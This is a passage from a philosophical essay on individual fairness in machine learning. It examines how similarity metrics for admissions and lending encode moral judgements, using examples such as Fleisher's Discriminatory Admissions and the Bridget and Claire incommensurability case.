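| White with 1400, black with 1400 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The first university can give the white applicant a chance of 0.80, the black applicant with 1400 a chance of 0.65 and the black applicant with 1250 a chance of 0.50. The second can give them 0.65, 0.80 and 0.65, in the same order. Both satisfy the condition under their own metrics. The two metrics assign the same distance between the applicants with equal scores, because a distance doesn't show which applicant should have the higher chance. The first university separates them because it expects the black applicant to do worse, and the second because it thinks the score understates what the black applicant can do.

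Fleisher thinks the second university is clearly better, even for readers who doubt that affirmative action is permissible. Showing this requires a moral judgement about when it is fair to count race, because the idea of similarity alone doesn't separate the two cases. Accuracy doesn't help either, since the discriminatory system is accurate. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to express ground truth where possible, but if the task is to predict who will succeed, a metric based on ground truth would favour the worse university.

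Someone might object that the first university has misdescribed its task, and should be looking for people who would succeed if others treated them decently. This is a good objection, but it is also a moral judgement made before anyone has measured the distance between any two people.

### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

Philosophers and lawyers faced this difficulty long before computer scientists did. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described a distribution as just when people's shares are proportional to their merit. He added that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats point to free birth, oligarchs to wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats to excellence, and the formula is compatible with all of these views. Bird and Adler (2020), in *The Idea of Equality*, note that Aristotle used this form of argument to defend unequal treatment, by arguing that some people are fundamentally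 unequal to others, and that later writers used it to defend equality.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is incomplete until someone says which similarities and differences are relevant. A statute largely settles this for a judge who applies it, but not for someone who asks whether the statute itself is just. An auditor who checks a lender against a published metric is in the judge's position, but whoever writes the metric has no such text to rely on.

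Peter Westen, an American law professor, went further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982) and proposed that people stop using the language of equality in moral and legal argument. Burton (1982) summarizes Westen's reasoning in *Comment On "Empty Ideas"* before attacking it. If the maxim covered only people who are alike in every respect, it would apply to nobody, because no two people are. Any two people are alike in some respect, so if that were enough, everyone would have to get the same treatment. These two readings correspond to the extreme metrics in Räz's argument, which put all people at distance 1 from each other or all at distance 0.

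"Alike" must therefore mean alike by some moral standard. But if that standard prescribes how to treat people, we can apply it to each person directly, and the maxim then adds nothing. If all citizens may demonstrate, for example, then a black citizen may demonstrate because she is a citizen, not because white citizens may. Waldron accepts this part of the argument and points out that black demonstrators whom the police keep dispersing would not be satisfied with a ban on all demonstrations.

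Westen's argument seems weaker against the Lipschitz condition than against the legal maxim, because it relies on a standard that prescribes how to treat each person, which a metric does not do. Once a college has given one applicant a certain chance of admission, the condition limits how much a similar applicant's chance can differ. The metric alone does not impose this limit.

In *Equality Revisited* (1997), Peters identifies a principle of roughly this kind. He agrees with Westen that the traditional formula is a tautology, but distinguishes it from the claim that one person's treatment is itself a reason for how to treat another. That claim isn't a tautology, but it has the awkward consequence that mistaken treatment becomes a reason too. If the college should never have given one applicant a chance of 0.9, the condition still requires nearly as high a chance for a similar applicant unless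 the college corrects both. Waldron quotes the philosopher William Frankena's example of a ruler who boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself, which is unjust but not unequal.

Burton's own reply to Westen is that rules, like equality, don't determine by themselves which similarities matter. Suppose one state makes it a crime to hang the governor in effigy, and another makes it a crime to hang anyone. Hanging the governor in effigy and hanging the actual governor both express a political opinion and harm the governor's interests. The First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", but those words don't settle which of these aspects matters. A court has to ask whether each act is more like making a speech against the governor or more like hanging one's spouse. Because the court works out what the rule covers by comparing cases, an argument that abolished comparisons would abolish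 rules too, so Burton concludes that we should keep both.

Many people who might help build a similarity metric may be able to tell that two applicants deserve about the same chance without being able to state a rule for admissions.

Erwin Chemerinsky, another law professor, argued in *In Defense of Equality* (1983) that Westen had shown only that equality is not sufficient. He thought we need the idea because without it we would not know that different treatment matters. Westen replied in *The Meaning of Equality in Law, Science, Math, and Morals* (1983) that equality's emptiness is part of what the word means.

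Waldron's reply is more useful for choosing a metric because it offers a way to choose between standards of relevance. His example is the distribution of gas masks in Israel during Iraqi missile attacks. The government gave masks to citizens but not to people in the occupied territories, and said that there were not enough for everyone. Equal treatment is no guide here, since it would have meant giving masks to no one. The government needed a rule of priority, which could have favoured citizens, rescue workers or the people most at risk.

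Waldron tests these rules by asking whose interests count in the argument for each one. Giving masks to rescue workers helps even those who go without, because they may need rescuing. Giving them to the most vulnerable brings people's risks closer together. If those with a sealed room face a 10% risk of harm in an attack and those without one face 50%, masks for the second group could lower their risk to nearly 10%. Giving masks only to citizens offers non-citizens nothing. A principle of equal concern for everyone the government rules therefore excludes the citizens-only policy, though Waldron admits that it doesn't settle the choice between the other two.

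The same test counts against the metric in Discriminatory Admissions. The university would have to tell a black applicant that it lowered her chances of admission because other people's racism has damaged her prospects. This seems to give no weight to her interests. But equal concern would not determine whether the second university should add 150 points or 50.

### What a metric adds to the judgements behind it

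Fleisher makes a charge like Westen's against individual fairness. We need the metric to find out what fairness requires, but we can't build the metric without knowing which features it is fair to count. So the condition can't be an informative definition of fairness. He accepts that it may still be a necessary condition, but necessary conditions can be uninformative. For example, being born on Earth has so far been necessary for getting into college, but it tells us very little about who will get in. He also infers that metrics built for other purposes, such as finding similar heart patients to help with a diagnosis, will usually lack the moral judgements that fairness needs.

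One reply is that the metric is useful because it combines judgements that people have already made. Fleisher finds this promising, although it means that the moral judgements come before the metric. In the example above, a scale for SAT scores and a 150-point correction determine the distance for all 499,500 pairs among a thousand applicants, and the condition then identifies each pair that the college treats too differently. This works only if a single number can combine everything that matters, which Fleisher doubts for many tasks.

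A metric can also expose conflicting judgements. Suppose an admissions committee believes that a white applicant who scored 1400 and a black applicant who scored 1250 are equally qualified, that any two applicants who scored 1400 are equally qualified, and that a black applicant who scored 1400 is clearly better qualified than one who scored 1250. Each judgement may sound reasonable alone, but the first two put both black applicants at distance 0 from the white applicant. By the triangle inequality, the black applicants must then be at distance 0 from each other, which contradicts the third judgement. The committee has to give up at least one of the three, and it might never have noticed the conflict by discussing one applicant at a time.

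A consistency test can miss a flawed metric, though. The metric in Discriminatory Admissions would pass because it is perfectly consistent.

Publishing the metric is probably a better safeguard. The first university's system learned to count race against applicants from the committee's past decisions, so people there may never have decided that it should. If the university had to publish a metric, someone would have to write down that being black lowers an applicant's standing by the equivalent of 150 points, and then defend it. This is a good reason to make metrics public, as Dwork and colleagues insist, even if the condition does not define fairness.

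Fleisher considers one more defence, which appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting moral principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. If accepting individual fairness makes our views more coherent, we may be justified in accepting it. He answers that being justified in accepting a principle does not make it a definition of fairness. That seems right, but a regulator doesn't need a definition of fairness if it has a requirement that identifies unfair decisions.

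### Whether to trust the measurements

The 150-point correction depends on a view about what SAT scores measure. Friedler and colleagues offer a general way to describe such views. They distinguish the *construct space*, which contains the qualities a decision-maker would ideally use, from the *observed space*, which contains what someone can measure. Each space has its own distances, and those in the construct space are by definition correct for the task. A college might care about grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, but have only a survey in which applicants rate themselves. An employer might care about knowledge of the job but observe years of experience. In their example, some systems for predicting reoffending use an even less direct measure, representing a person's propensity to commit crime by a family history of crime.

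Friedler and colleagues call a rule fair if it gives similar outcomes to people who are close in the construct space. Nobody can observe that space, so anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about it.

One assumption, called "what you see is what you get", is that the construct space and the observed space are essentially the same. Formally, moving from one to the other changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups hardly differ in the construct space. Formally, the Earthmover distance between any two groups in that space is close to 0, so any large gap between groups in the observed space comes from how the qualities are measured.

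These assumptions lead to different metrics. In an example from Binns's paper, an applicant from group A has an SAT score of 1500 and an applicant from group B has 1600. Members of group A face more adversity, and the college believes that this lowers their scores by 100 points on average. As before, let a difference of 100 points count as a distance of 0.1. If the college trusts the scores, the distance between the two applicants is 0.1. If it assumes that the groups have equal underlying ability and that each member of A has lost the same 100 points, the distance is 0. A rule that gives the applicant from B a 0.8 chance of admission and the applicant from A a 0.7 chance is fair to this pair under the first metric and unfair under the second.

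The second metric needs the extra assumption that everyone in A has lost the same amount. "We're all equal" is a claim about whole groups, so it doesn't determine where any one person belongs. Suppose that half of group A had no tutoring and lost 200 points, while the other half had tutoring and lost none. The average loss is still 100. But if two applicants from A both scored 1300, the one without tutoring now resembles someone from B with 1500, and the one with tutoring resembles someone from B with 1300. Adding 100 points is wrong for both. A college that wants to be fair to individuals would do better to correct for tutoring, if it knows who had it.

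Friedler and colleagues prove that each assumption supports a different kind of safeguard. If measurement changes distances by at most 0.01 and the decision rule changes them by at most 0.02, then people's outcomes are at most 0.03 further apart than their true qualities. So a college that is right to trust its data can achieve fairness by giving similar outcomes to applicants who look similar in that data. If the groups' true qualities are equal, the college can avoid discrimination by giving the groups equal outcomes. But if their true qualities differ, equal outcomes give members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group.

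Both assumptions may be wrong. Friedler and colleagues acknowledge that biased measurement can exaggerate a real difference, and Binns adds that a disadvantaged group might be better qualified than everyone else once the college accounts for the bias.

Evidence may not settle which assumption to make. Friedler and colleagues cite research which found that verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African-American test-takers, which is a reason to distrust raw scores. But *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), which criticises their model, stresses that the construct space is unknowable. Structural bias and non-discrimination, as Friedler and colleagues define them, both compare something known with something unknowable, so nobody can measure either directly. Researchers can test one measurement against another, such as SAT scores against later grades, but in Discriminatory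 Admissions the later grades reflect racism too.

Evidence may also fail to settle the matter because "we're all equal" does not have to be a factual claim. Friedler and colleagues give it two readings, which they treat as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. The first is that the groups have the same abilities. The second is that they may differ in ability or achievement, but for reasons outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools, so the decision should ignore the difference. Data on how well applicants can do calculus could refute the first reading but not the second, which is a moral position. A college that accepts the first reading can expect the students it admits to do equally well, while one that accepts only the second should probably plan for extra teaching.

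### The same commitments in two forms

Binns argues that if the main disagreement is about what causes the differences between groups, it isn't really a disagreement between individual and group fairness. He starts from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off because of bad luck but may be worse off because of their own free choices. A luck egalitarian can build this view into a metric by correcting for circumstances, or into a group requirement by demanding equal outcomes where unequal ones would reflect bad luck.

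He illustrates this with a bank whose records show that men have repaid loans more often than women. If the bank concludes that unjust social structures caused the difference, it can adopt statistical parity, or it can keep individual fairness and adjust the women's records in the metric. If it concludes that personal choices caused the difference, it can use an unadjusted metric, or it can require equal calibration, a group measure under which a given score means the same chance of repayment for men and women.

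On Binns's account, the familiar conflict between an unadjusted metric and statistical parity arises because they rest on opposite views of why men and women differ. An adjusted metric conflicts with equal calibration for the same reason. Adjusting the metric also removes an advantage that people often claim for individual fairness, because a man who loses a loan to a woman with a worse repayment record can complain just as he could under statistical parity.

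Binns argues convincingly that group and individual fairness measures can share a moral aim, but they don't give people the same protection. A bank can satisfy statistical parity by vetting men carefully and lending to the same share of women, chosen at random. Individual fairness under an adjusted metric would rule that out, because a woman with a good record must get nearly the same chance of a loan as a man whose record matches hers after the adjustment.

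His example also combines two kinds of injustice. Clerks may have given men more time to repay, so that the records make men look more reliable than they are. Women may also be more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses, in which case some of them really are more likely to miss a payment. A bank could agree to correct for the clerks' leniency, since that makes the metric more accurate, but refuse to correct for single parenthood, since it would then be paying for a disadvantage it may not have caused. Binns recognises that how far decision-makers must make up for existing inequalities is a separate and perhaps more contentious question.

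He also rejects the idea that individual fairness is distinctive in treating people as individuals. Aristotle thought that general statements cannot be right about some matters, and some lawyers infer that each person deserves an assessment of their own case. A system that satisfies the Lipschitz condition doesn't provide this. It gives the same probabilities to everyone with the same recorded features, whatever else is true of them, so it still generalises, but about smaller groups.

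### Who may decide

Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric, but they also raised the possibility of letting people choose their own. An online service could offer each user a menu of metrics, each protecting certain attributes. They left open whether it makes sense to apply different metrics to different people. The fairness condition needs one distance for each pair of people, so if x wants the service to ignore income and y doesn't, someone else has to decide how far apart they are.

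Cerbone (2021), in *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics*, treats public agreement as the solution to this circularity. He draws on an early essay by John Rawls in which members of a society choose the rules by which they will all be judged. If the people a system will sort have agreed to its metric, they have at least some reason to accept its results. The metric's authority then comes from how people chose it, so nobody needs to know beforehand which similarities are right.

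But people may agree because they have little choice. Cerbone imagines a company whose delivery robots avoid certain neighbourhoods because of data shaped by racially biased policing. He suggests that customers might have to agree to a safety ranking of their areas, which would be fair on Rawls's account. A customer in a low-ranked area who needs deliveries may accept the ranking only because refusing would mean getting none.

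In his later work, Rawls addresses this problem with the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be the white or the black applicant would have little reason to accept the metric in Discriminatory Admissions. Cerbone suggests that algorithms may learn behind a sort of veil, since they have no self to favour. This is unconvincing, because a system can reproduce the preferences of people who knew exactly whom they were favouring, as Fleisher's first university shows.

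The veil describes an imagined agreement, whereas Dwork and colleagues refer to an approximation that society has actually agreed on. Societies can agree on terrible things. Waldron quotes Hastings Rashdall, an English philosopher who wrote in 1907 that the well-being, and perhaps the lives, of countless Chinese and black people would have to be sacrificed so that a much smaller number of white people could have a higher life. A metric that reflected a consensus among people like Rashdall would have been indefensible, even though it was public and open to discussion. Cerbone himself warns designers not to leave the decision entirely to society. Public agreement seems safer within a limit that a majority can't vote away, such as Waldron's equal concern.

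Courts also limit which differences can count, and philosophers would not always choose the same limits. *Equality and Identity Hierarchy* recounts how the US Supreme Court, in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, struck down the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions policy, which gave minority applicants a fixed number of points. The Court held that this failed to treat applicants as individuals. A fixed 150-point correction works the same way. In 2023 the Court went further and ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Fleisher's second university could not lawfully use its metric in the United States today, however strong the moral case for it.

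Binns asks whether the institution should have the power to decide. Even if a bank correctly identifies the injustices behind its data and adjusts for them competently, its customers can still ask what entitles it to use a model to make such consequential decisions about them. He thinks an institution that must make contested moral assumptions that go beyond its data may reasonably conclude that it should not use machine learning for the task.

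## Whether one number can express how alike two people are

A college may know exactly which differences between applicants should count and still not know how far apart two applicants are. Individual fairness requires a distance for every pair of applicants, including pairs with different strengths.

### What makes a distance a metric

In mathematics, a metric is never negative, gives everyone a distance of 0 from themselves, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality. Dwork and colleagues drop the triangle inequality in a footnote, but their theorems on the Earthmover distance and on fair affirmative action assume it.

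In the psychology paper *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argues that people's judgements of similarity don't reliably meet any of these requirements. In recognition experiments, people sometimes identify an object as a different object more often than as itself. If we measure similarity by how often people identify one object as another, the object is more similar to something else than to itself. Symmetry fails because people compare the less prominent thing with the more prominent one. They say that a son resembles his father, rather than the reverse, and they judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea. Tversky adapts an example from William James to argue against the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia because of its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

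Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, the similarity of a to b is

θf(A and B) − αf(A but not B) − βf(B but not A),

where f measures how prominent the features are and θ, α and β are weights. When α is larger than β, a's own features count for more than b's, so North Korea can resemble China more than the reverse. The problem is still current. Kaushik and Thompson (2024), in *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, report that modern geometric models have difficulty capturing such judgements, and *Tversky Neural Networks* builds his approach into deep learning.

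Violations of symmetry and the triangle inequality matter less for individual fairness than they seem to, because the outcome distance D is itself a metric. Suppose a panel puts applicants x and y 0.1 apart, y and z 0.1 apart, and x and z 0.8 apart. If a rule treats each of the two close pairs at most 0.1 apart, it can't treat x and z more than 0.2 apart, so the 0.8 has no effect. If the panel puts x at 0.1 from y but y at 0.3 from x, the rule can't treat them more than 0.1 apart. A panel whose distances violate these requirements therefore imposes a stricter condition than it may have intended.

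Giving up symmetry could be useful if the condition also depended on who gets the higher chance. A college could let the stronger of two applicants have a chance of admission up to 15 percentage points higher than the weaker one's, but never a lower one. This would prevent a ranking from being completely reversed, which the ordinary condition allows, but someone would have to judge which applicant is stronger.

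### Bridget and Claire

Fleisher argues that sometimes nobody can say how alike two people are, and that similarity metrics are impossible in those cases. His argument doesn't use the triangle inequality, so it applies to any measure that gives each pair of people a number.

An admissions committee wants students who will succeed, achieve something intellectually and contribute to a diverse and nurturing community. It has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won several student science competitions. The committee can't decide between them. It then learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320, but it still can't decide.

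Fleisher thinks it is reasonable to judge that neither Bridget nor Claire is the better applicant, both when Claire scores 1300 and when she scores 1320. Claire is clearly a better applicant with 1320 than with 1300, so if she and Bridget had been equally good at first, the extra 20 points would have put her ahead. They were therefore not equally good, although neither was better.

To turn this into a problem about distances, he introduces Alice, the ideal applicant. Someone's distance from Alice is how far they fall short of the ideal. If A, B and C stand for Alice, Bridget and Claire, and C+ for Claire with her higher score, then:

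- d(A, B) = d(A, C), because the committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire.
- d(A, B) = d(A, C+), because the higher score doesn't help it to choose.
- d(A, C+) < d(A, C), because the higher score brings Claire closer to the ideal.

The two equations imply that d(A, C+) and d(A, C) both equal d(A, B), and therefore each other. This contradicts the inequality. Fleisher concludes that no numerical similarity measure can exist for a task that involves incommensurable values, which have no common measure and can't be traded off in any straightforward way.

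### Why such choices are hard

Philosophers have discussed this kind of case for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, where making the legal career slightly better doesn't settle the choice. Some philosophers attribute the difficulty to ignorance. On their view, one applicant is better or the two are exactly equal, but the committee doesn't know which. Others hold that the two are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between their merits.

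Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be "on a par" in creativity. To show that the two are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with this last sculptor. Chang holds that a small change in one respect can't make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable with everyone in the line, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", like the argument that a heap of sand always remains a heap because removing one grain never stops it from being one.

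John Broome, writing in a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, argues that these hard cases are only cases of vagueness. We can make a vague word precise in several acceptable ways, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the committee thinks that Bridget's volunteering and Claire's competitions are each worth somewhere between 100 and 200 SAT points. Bridget is ahead by up to 100 points on some weightings, and Claire is ahead by up to 100 on others. With her higher score, Claire is anywhere from 80 points behind to 120 points ahead, so the committee still can't say who is better, even though she does 20 points better than before on every weighting. This matches all the committee's judgements without a contradiction, because no single weighting makes both of Fleisher's equations true.

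In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang replies that we can settle by stipulation whether a balding man is bald, but we can't settle a hard choice that way. If the committee declared that volunteering is worth 150 points and competitions 140, whether Bridget is the better applicant would still be an open question. This seems to me to describe accurately how such choices feel to the people who face them, but Broome's account is easier to use for building a metric.

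### Whether the contradiction follows

Fleisher infers from the committee's indecision that Bridget and Claire are equally far from Alice, though he has just argued that they are not equally good. His best reply is that if neither distance is smaller, the two must be equal. This shows that distances from an ideal applicant can't reproduce the committee's preferences exactly. But individual fairness doesn't need them to, because it limits how differently the college treats people and never requires the college to prefer whoever is closer to Alice.

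The argument also treats similarity as closeness to an ideal. Fleisher says this only makes the argument easier to state, but the argument seems to depend on it. If Alice were an ordinary applicant with a score of 1200, the extra 20 points would take Claire further from her, and the inequality would be false.

Two applicants can also be equally far from the ideal but very unlike each other. Suppose Alice has a score of 1600, has volunteered and won competitions, and has the same grades as the others. As before, 100 SAT points count as a distance of 0.1. Each activity counts as 0.15, and the distance between two applicants is the sum of their differences. If Bridget and Claire had equal scores, both would be 0.45 from Alice but 0.30 from each other. Claire's higher score puts her 0.43 from Alice and 0.32 from Bridget. These distances meet all the requirements for a metric.

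But this metric would let the college give Claire a chance of admission 30 points higher than Bridget's just because their strengths are different. If neither is the better applicant, Bridget could reasonably complain. A metric for fairness apparently has to measure how much people differ in their claim to the outcome, which brings it closer to a measure of quality and so to Fleisher's problem. Dwork and colleagues similarly remark that a credit score looks like a measure of quality rather than similarity, and that this interpretation is no longer clear when a metric covers several attributes.

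Even a metric that compares people's claims can avoid the contradiction. It could put Bridget 0.05 from Claire whether Claire scores 1300 or 1320, and put the two versions of Claire 0.02 apart. Alice could be 0.49 from Bridget, 0.50 from Claire with 1300 and 0.48 from Claire with 1320. These distances satisfy the triangle inequality. A small distance can therefore represent two applicants who are neither exactly equal nor clearly ranked, as long as nobody reads the distances from Alice as a ranking.

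### How much volunteering is worth

The harder problem is that the committee's judgements don't explain why the distance between Bridget and Claire should be 0.05 rather than 0.01 or 0.15, yet this number determines how much worse the college may treat one of them. Even a committee that could rank them might not know how much better one is than the other. Some philosophers reserve the word "incommensurable" for this situation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This alone is a problem for individual fairness, which needs the size of the difference as well as the order.

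*Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes the similarity of two people as an "essentially contested construct", meaning that people understand it in several ways depending on the context. Even under a single understanding, measuring similarity involves subjective or personal aspects of people's lives. The paper therefore argues that any practical measure will probably leave out part of what similarity means, and it criticises work on individual fairness for playing this down. Agreeing on a number for volunteering would not remove the difficulty if people meant different things by a good applicant.

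Fleisher sees it as an advantage of group fairness that it doesn't need a metric between people. This is true of statistical parity, since a college can compare admission rates without knowing how qualified any applicant is. But if the college wants to compare how often it rejects qualified applicants from each group, it has to decide who is qualified, which may still require weighing volunteering against science competitions.

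### Doing without a single metric

Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ordering, which ranks some cases and leaves others unranked. He worries that it would have to tie Bridget with both versions of Claire, although Claire's application clearly improved. But it can rank Claire with 1320 above Claire with 1300 and leave Bridget unranked against both. The bigger problem, which he also mentions, is that an ordering doesn't measure how large the differences are. Suppose we know only that applicant x is more like y than like z. The college must then treat x and y at least as similarly as x and z, but it can still give x a 0.9 chance and y a 0.3 chance, as long as z's chance is 0.3 or less. So y is no longer guaranteed that a small difference from x will have only a small effect.

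Another possibility is to sort people into bands. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *Computing Apples and Oranges?*, discuss the philosopher Nien-hê Hsieh's idea that some values are "clumpy", like exam grades, so that everyone in a band counts as exactly equal. If Bridget and Claire are in the same band, their distance is 0 and the college must give them the same chance. This protects Bridget well, but Claire's extra 20 points make no difference unless they put her in a higher band. As with other sharp cut-offs, two nearly identical applicants on either side of a boundary may also get very different treatment.

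A college could instead keep a set of acceptable metrics, one for each weighting in Broome's account. The distance between Bridget and Claire then ranges from 0 to 0.10, depending on how much their activities are worth. With Claire's higher score, it ranges from 0 to 0.12. The distance between the two versions of Claire is 0.02 under every metric in the set.

The protection this gives depends on which metrics the college has to satisfy. If it must satisfy all of them, Bridget must get the same chance as Claire with a score of 1300, because some weighting makes them equal. She must also get the same chance as Claire with 1320, because another weighting makes those two equal. So both versions of Claire must get the same chance, although every metric in the set puts them 0.02 apart. The same reasoning applies to anyone with Claire's record and a score from 1200 to 1400, so the college cannot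 reward score differences among these applicants, even though everyone agrees they are relevant.

If the college only has to stay within the largest distance for each pair, it can reward Claire's higher score, but it can also give Bridget a chance of admission 10 percentage points lower than Claire's when both have 1300. This rule resolves every doubt about the weights in the college's favor. A compromise would require the college to choose one metric from the set and satisfy it for every pair of applicants. The college couldn't then count volunteering heavily for one pair and lightly for the next, although it could still choose the weighting that suited it best.

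It might be simpler to constrain only the pairs that people agree are alike. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) notes that people have strong intuitions about whether two individuals are similar but find it hard to give a distance between them. Its method needs judgements on only a sample of pairs. *FairExpand* (2025) also works with partial similarity information, but for network data.

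In the extreme case, every pair of people is at distance 0 or 1. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) calls this a trivial metric, though it notes that the metric may still offer meaningful protection to people who are equivalent. But if the college assigns distance 0 to any two otherwise identical applicants within 10 SAT points of each other, a chain of such pairs forces it to give applicants with scores of 1000 and 1600 the same chance of admission. A small positive distance for each close pair avoids this, but then someone has to choose the number.

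Constraints on clear pairs can detect some inconsistencies even in hard cases. Broome, in Andersson and Herlitz's collection, describes a student in wartime France who decides to stay with his mother rather than make a fairly safe journey to join the Free French Forces. The next day he chooses a more dangerous journey over staying. Broome argues that at least one of these choices must be wrong, even if the question of which one has no answer. A college makes a similar mistake if it gives Claire, with 1300, a chance of 0.9, Bridget a chance of 0.6, and an applicant with Claire's record and 1320 a chance of 0.3. A constraint on the two applicants with Claire's record is enough to detect the mistake, with no need to compare either of them with Bridget.

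This approach gives up protection for pairs that nobody can confidently compare. The college could give both applicants with Claire's record a chance of 0.9 and Bridget 0.1 without breaking any constraint. This is a serious gap, because *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* also observes that people find it harder to compare individuals from different groups than from the same group, and comparisons between groups often matter most for detecting discrimination.

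Finally, each person could have their own metric, a possibility that Dwork and colleagues raised for online services but left open. This seems most workable where one user's choice does little harm to others, as when someone asks an advertising service to ignore their income. College places are scarce, so applicants would have a reason to choose strategically. An applicant with a test score of 1000 could pick a metric that ignores test scores and be at distance 0 from an otherwise identical applicant with 1600. If the college always used the smaller of the two applicants' distances, it would have to give both the same chance of admission. If it used the larger, the lower-scoring applicant's choice would matter only if the higher-scoring applicant made the same choice. In either case, applicants would no longer have a common standard for challenging decisions.

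## Deriving the metric from data

A college has far too many pairs of applicants to set each distance by hand. It can derive the distances from data, but only after someone makes an assumption about what the data mean.

Even a simple metric requires a judgment about how much each feature should count. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) acknowledges that choosing a metric takes deep knowledge of the field, then uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance between people's features "for simplicity". Euclidean distance counts one unit of every feature equally, so the result depends on the units. Two borrowers whose incomes differ by $3,000 and whose ages differ by four years are 5 apart if the lender records income in thousands of dollars, and about 3,000 apart if it records income in dollars. Dividing each feature by its spread in the population removes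 the dependence on units. But a given difference then counts for more in a feature that varies less across the population, whether or not that feature should matter more.

### Using an existing score

A lender that already has credit scores can use the difference between two people's scores, divided by the score range, as d. On a scale from 300 to 850, borrowers with scores of 700 and 645 are 0.1 apart. This assumes that the score contains everything relevant to the loan and nothing else, and that a point means the same for everyone. Two borrowers with scores of 700 are at distance 0 even if one lost her job yesterday. If past clerks gave men more time to repay, as in Binns's example, a man and a woman with scores of 700 are also at distance 0, although the woman is probably the more reliable borrower.

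A metric derived from a score also can't reveal faults in that score. Suppose the lender increases each person's chance of a loan linearly with their score, from 0 at 300 points to 1 at 850. The outcome distance between any two people then equals d exactly, so the lender always satisfies the condition, even if the score is bad. The test can still detect loan officers who depart from the score.

### Weighting features by how well they predict

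A credit score is a prediction, and a developer can train a similar predictor for almost any task. Dwork and colleagues suggested that existing machine learning techniques could partly automate building a metric. Eva takes this to mean weighting each feature by how well it predicts the outcome. If the task is to predict who will like the next James Bond film, two people are similar when they are alike in the traits that predict liking it. This approach assumes that people who are likely to have the same outcome deserve the same treatment.

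Eva first objects that this starts a regress. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an algorithm h is fair, and gets the metric from a second algorithm, h\*. If h\* is biased, the metric will be too. Testing h\* with the Lipschitz condition requires another metric, which would have to come from a third algorithm, and so on. The regulator could hold h\* to some other fairness requirement, but Eva thinks it would have to explain why the Lipschitz condition applies to one predictive algorithm and not to another. The regulator could also accept h\* without testing it, which he calls "blind faith".

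Fleisher's Discriminatory Admissions shows that a similarity metric derived from data can carry the effects of racism, because an accurate predictor of student success in that case would reflect them.

The regress stops if people can inspect h\* and defend its features and weights on moral grounds, since that doesn't require another metric. This may be feasible for a formula with ten features, but hardly for a neural network with thousands of inputs. Even when it is feasible, the defence rests on the moral argument, and h\*'s predictive accuracy adds little to it.

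Eva's second objection is that equally accurate predictors can imply very different metrics. Suppose a lender's records show whether each of 1,000 past borrowers had a steady job and whether they had savings. Of the 400 who had both, 90% repaid, compared with 10% of the 400 who had neither. Half of the 100 with only a job repaid, as did half of the 100 with only savings.

A model that uses only jobs gives people with a job an 82% chance of repaying and everyone else 18%. A model that uses only savings produces the same two figures for people with and without savings. A model that uses both features gives 90%, 50% or 10%. If the lender predicts whichever result is more likely, each model is right about 820 of the 1,000 borrowers. Let the distance between two people be the difference between their predicted chances:

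| Pair of borrowers | Jobs only | Savings only | Both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with only a job, one with only savings | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| One with only a job, one with both | 0 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| One with only a job, one with neither | 0.64 | 0 | 0.40 |

The jobs metric requires a lender to treat someone with a job but no savings exactly like someone with both, while the savings metric requires it to treat the same person exactly like someone with neither. A stricter measure of accuracy, which scores the predicted probabilities, would favour the model that uses both features. But the jobs and savings models would still tie on any measure of accuracy, because the records are symmetrical between the two features. Such ties are common in larger problems, and statisticians call them the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

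Eva doubts that there is a principled way to choose among such metrics. Letting each person pick one doesn't help, he argues, because many people will have no preference. Someone from an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might also pick a metric that can't detect racial bias, and the algorithm would then count as fair to that person only because of that choice. He also doesn't think human judgement could generally settle which metric to use. It might in the lending example, since a regulator could prefer jobs to savings because savings often reflect inherited wealth. This is a good reason, but a moral one. When hundreds of features interact, Eva's doubt seems justified.

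### Placing one group among another

Dwork and colleagues expected machine learning to work best for pairs of people within the same group. They thought comparing people from different groups might require human insight and knowledge of the field, and they proposed building the metric in two steps. The first step uses data to set the distances within the general population, T. In the second, people who know both groups match each member of the protected group, S, with a member of T.

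Suppose the data put one finance student in T at a distance of 0.3 from a second and 0.8 from a third. An expert matches one engineering student in S with the first finance student and another with the third. The first engineer is then 0.3 from the second finance student, and the two engineers are 0.8 apart. If S has 100 members and T has 900, the experts make 100 matches, which determine all 90,000 distances between the groups.

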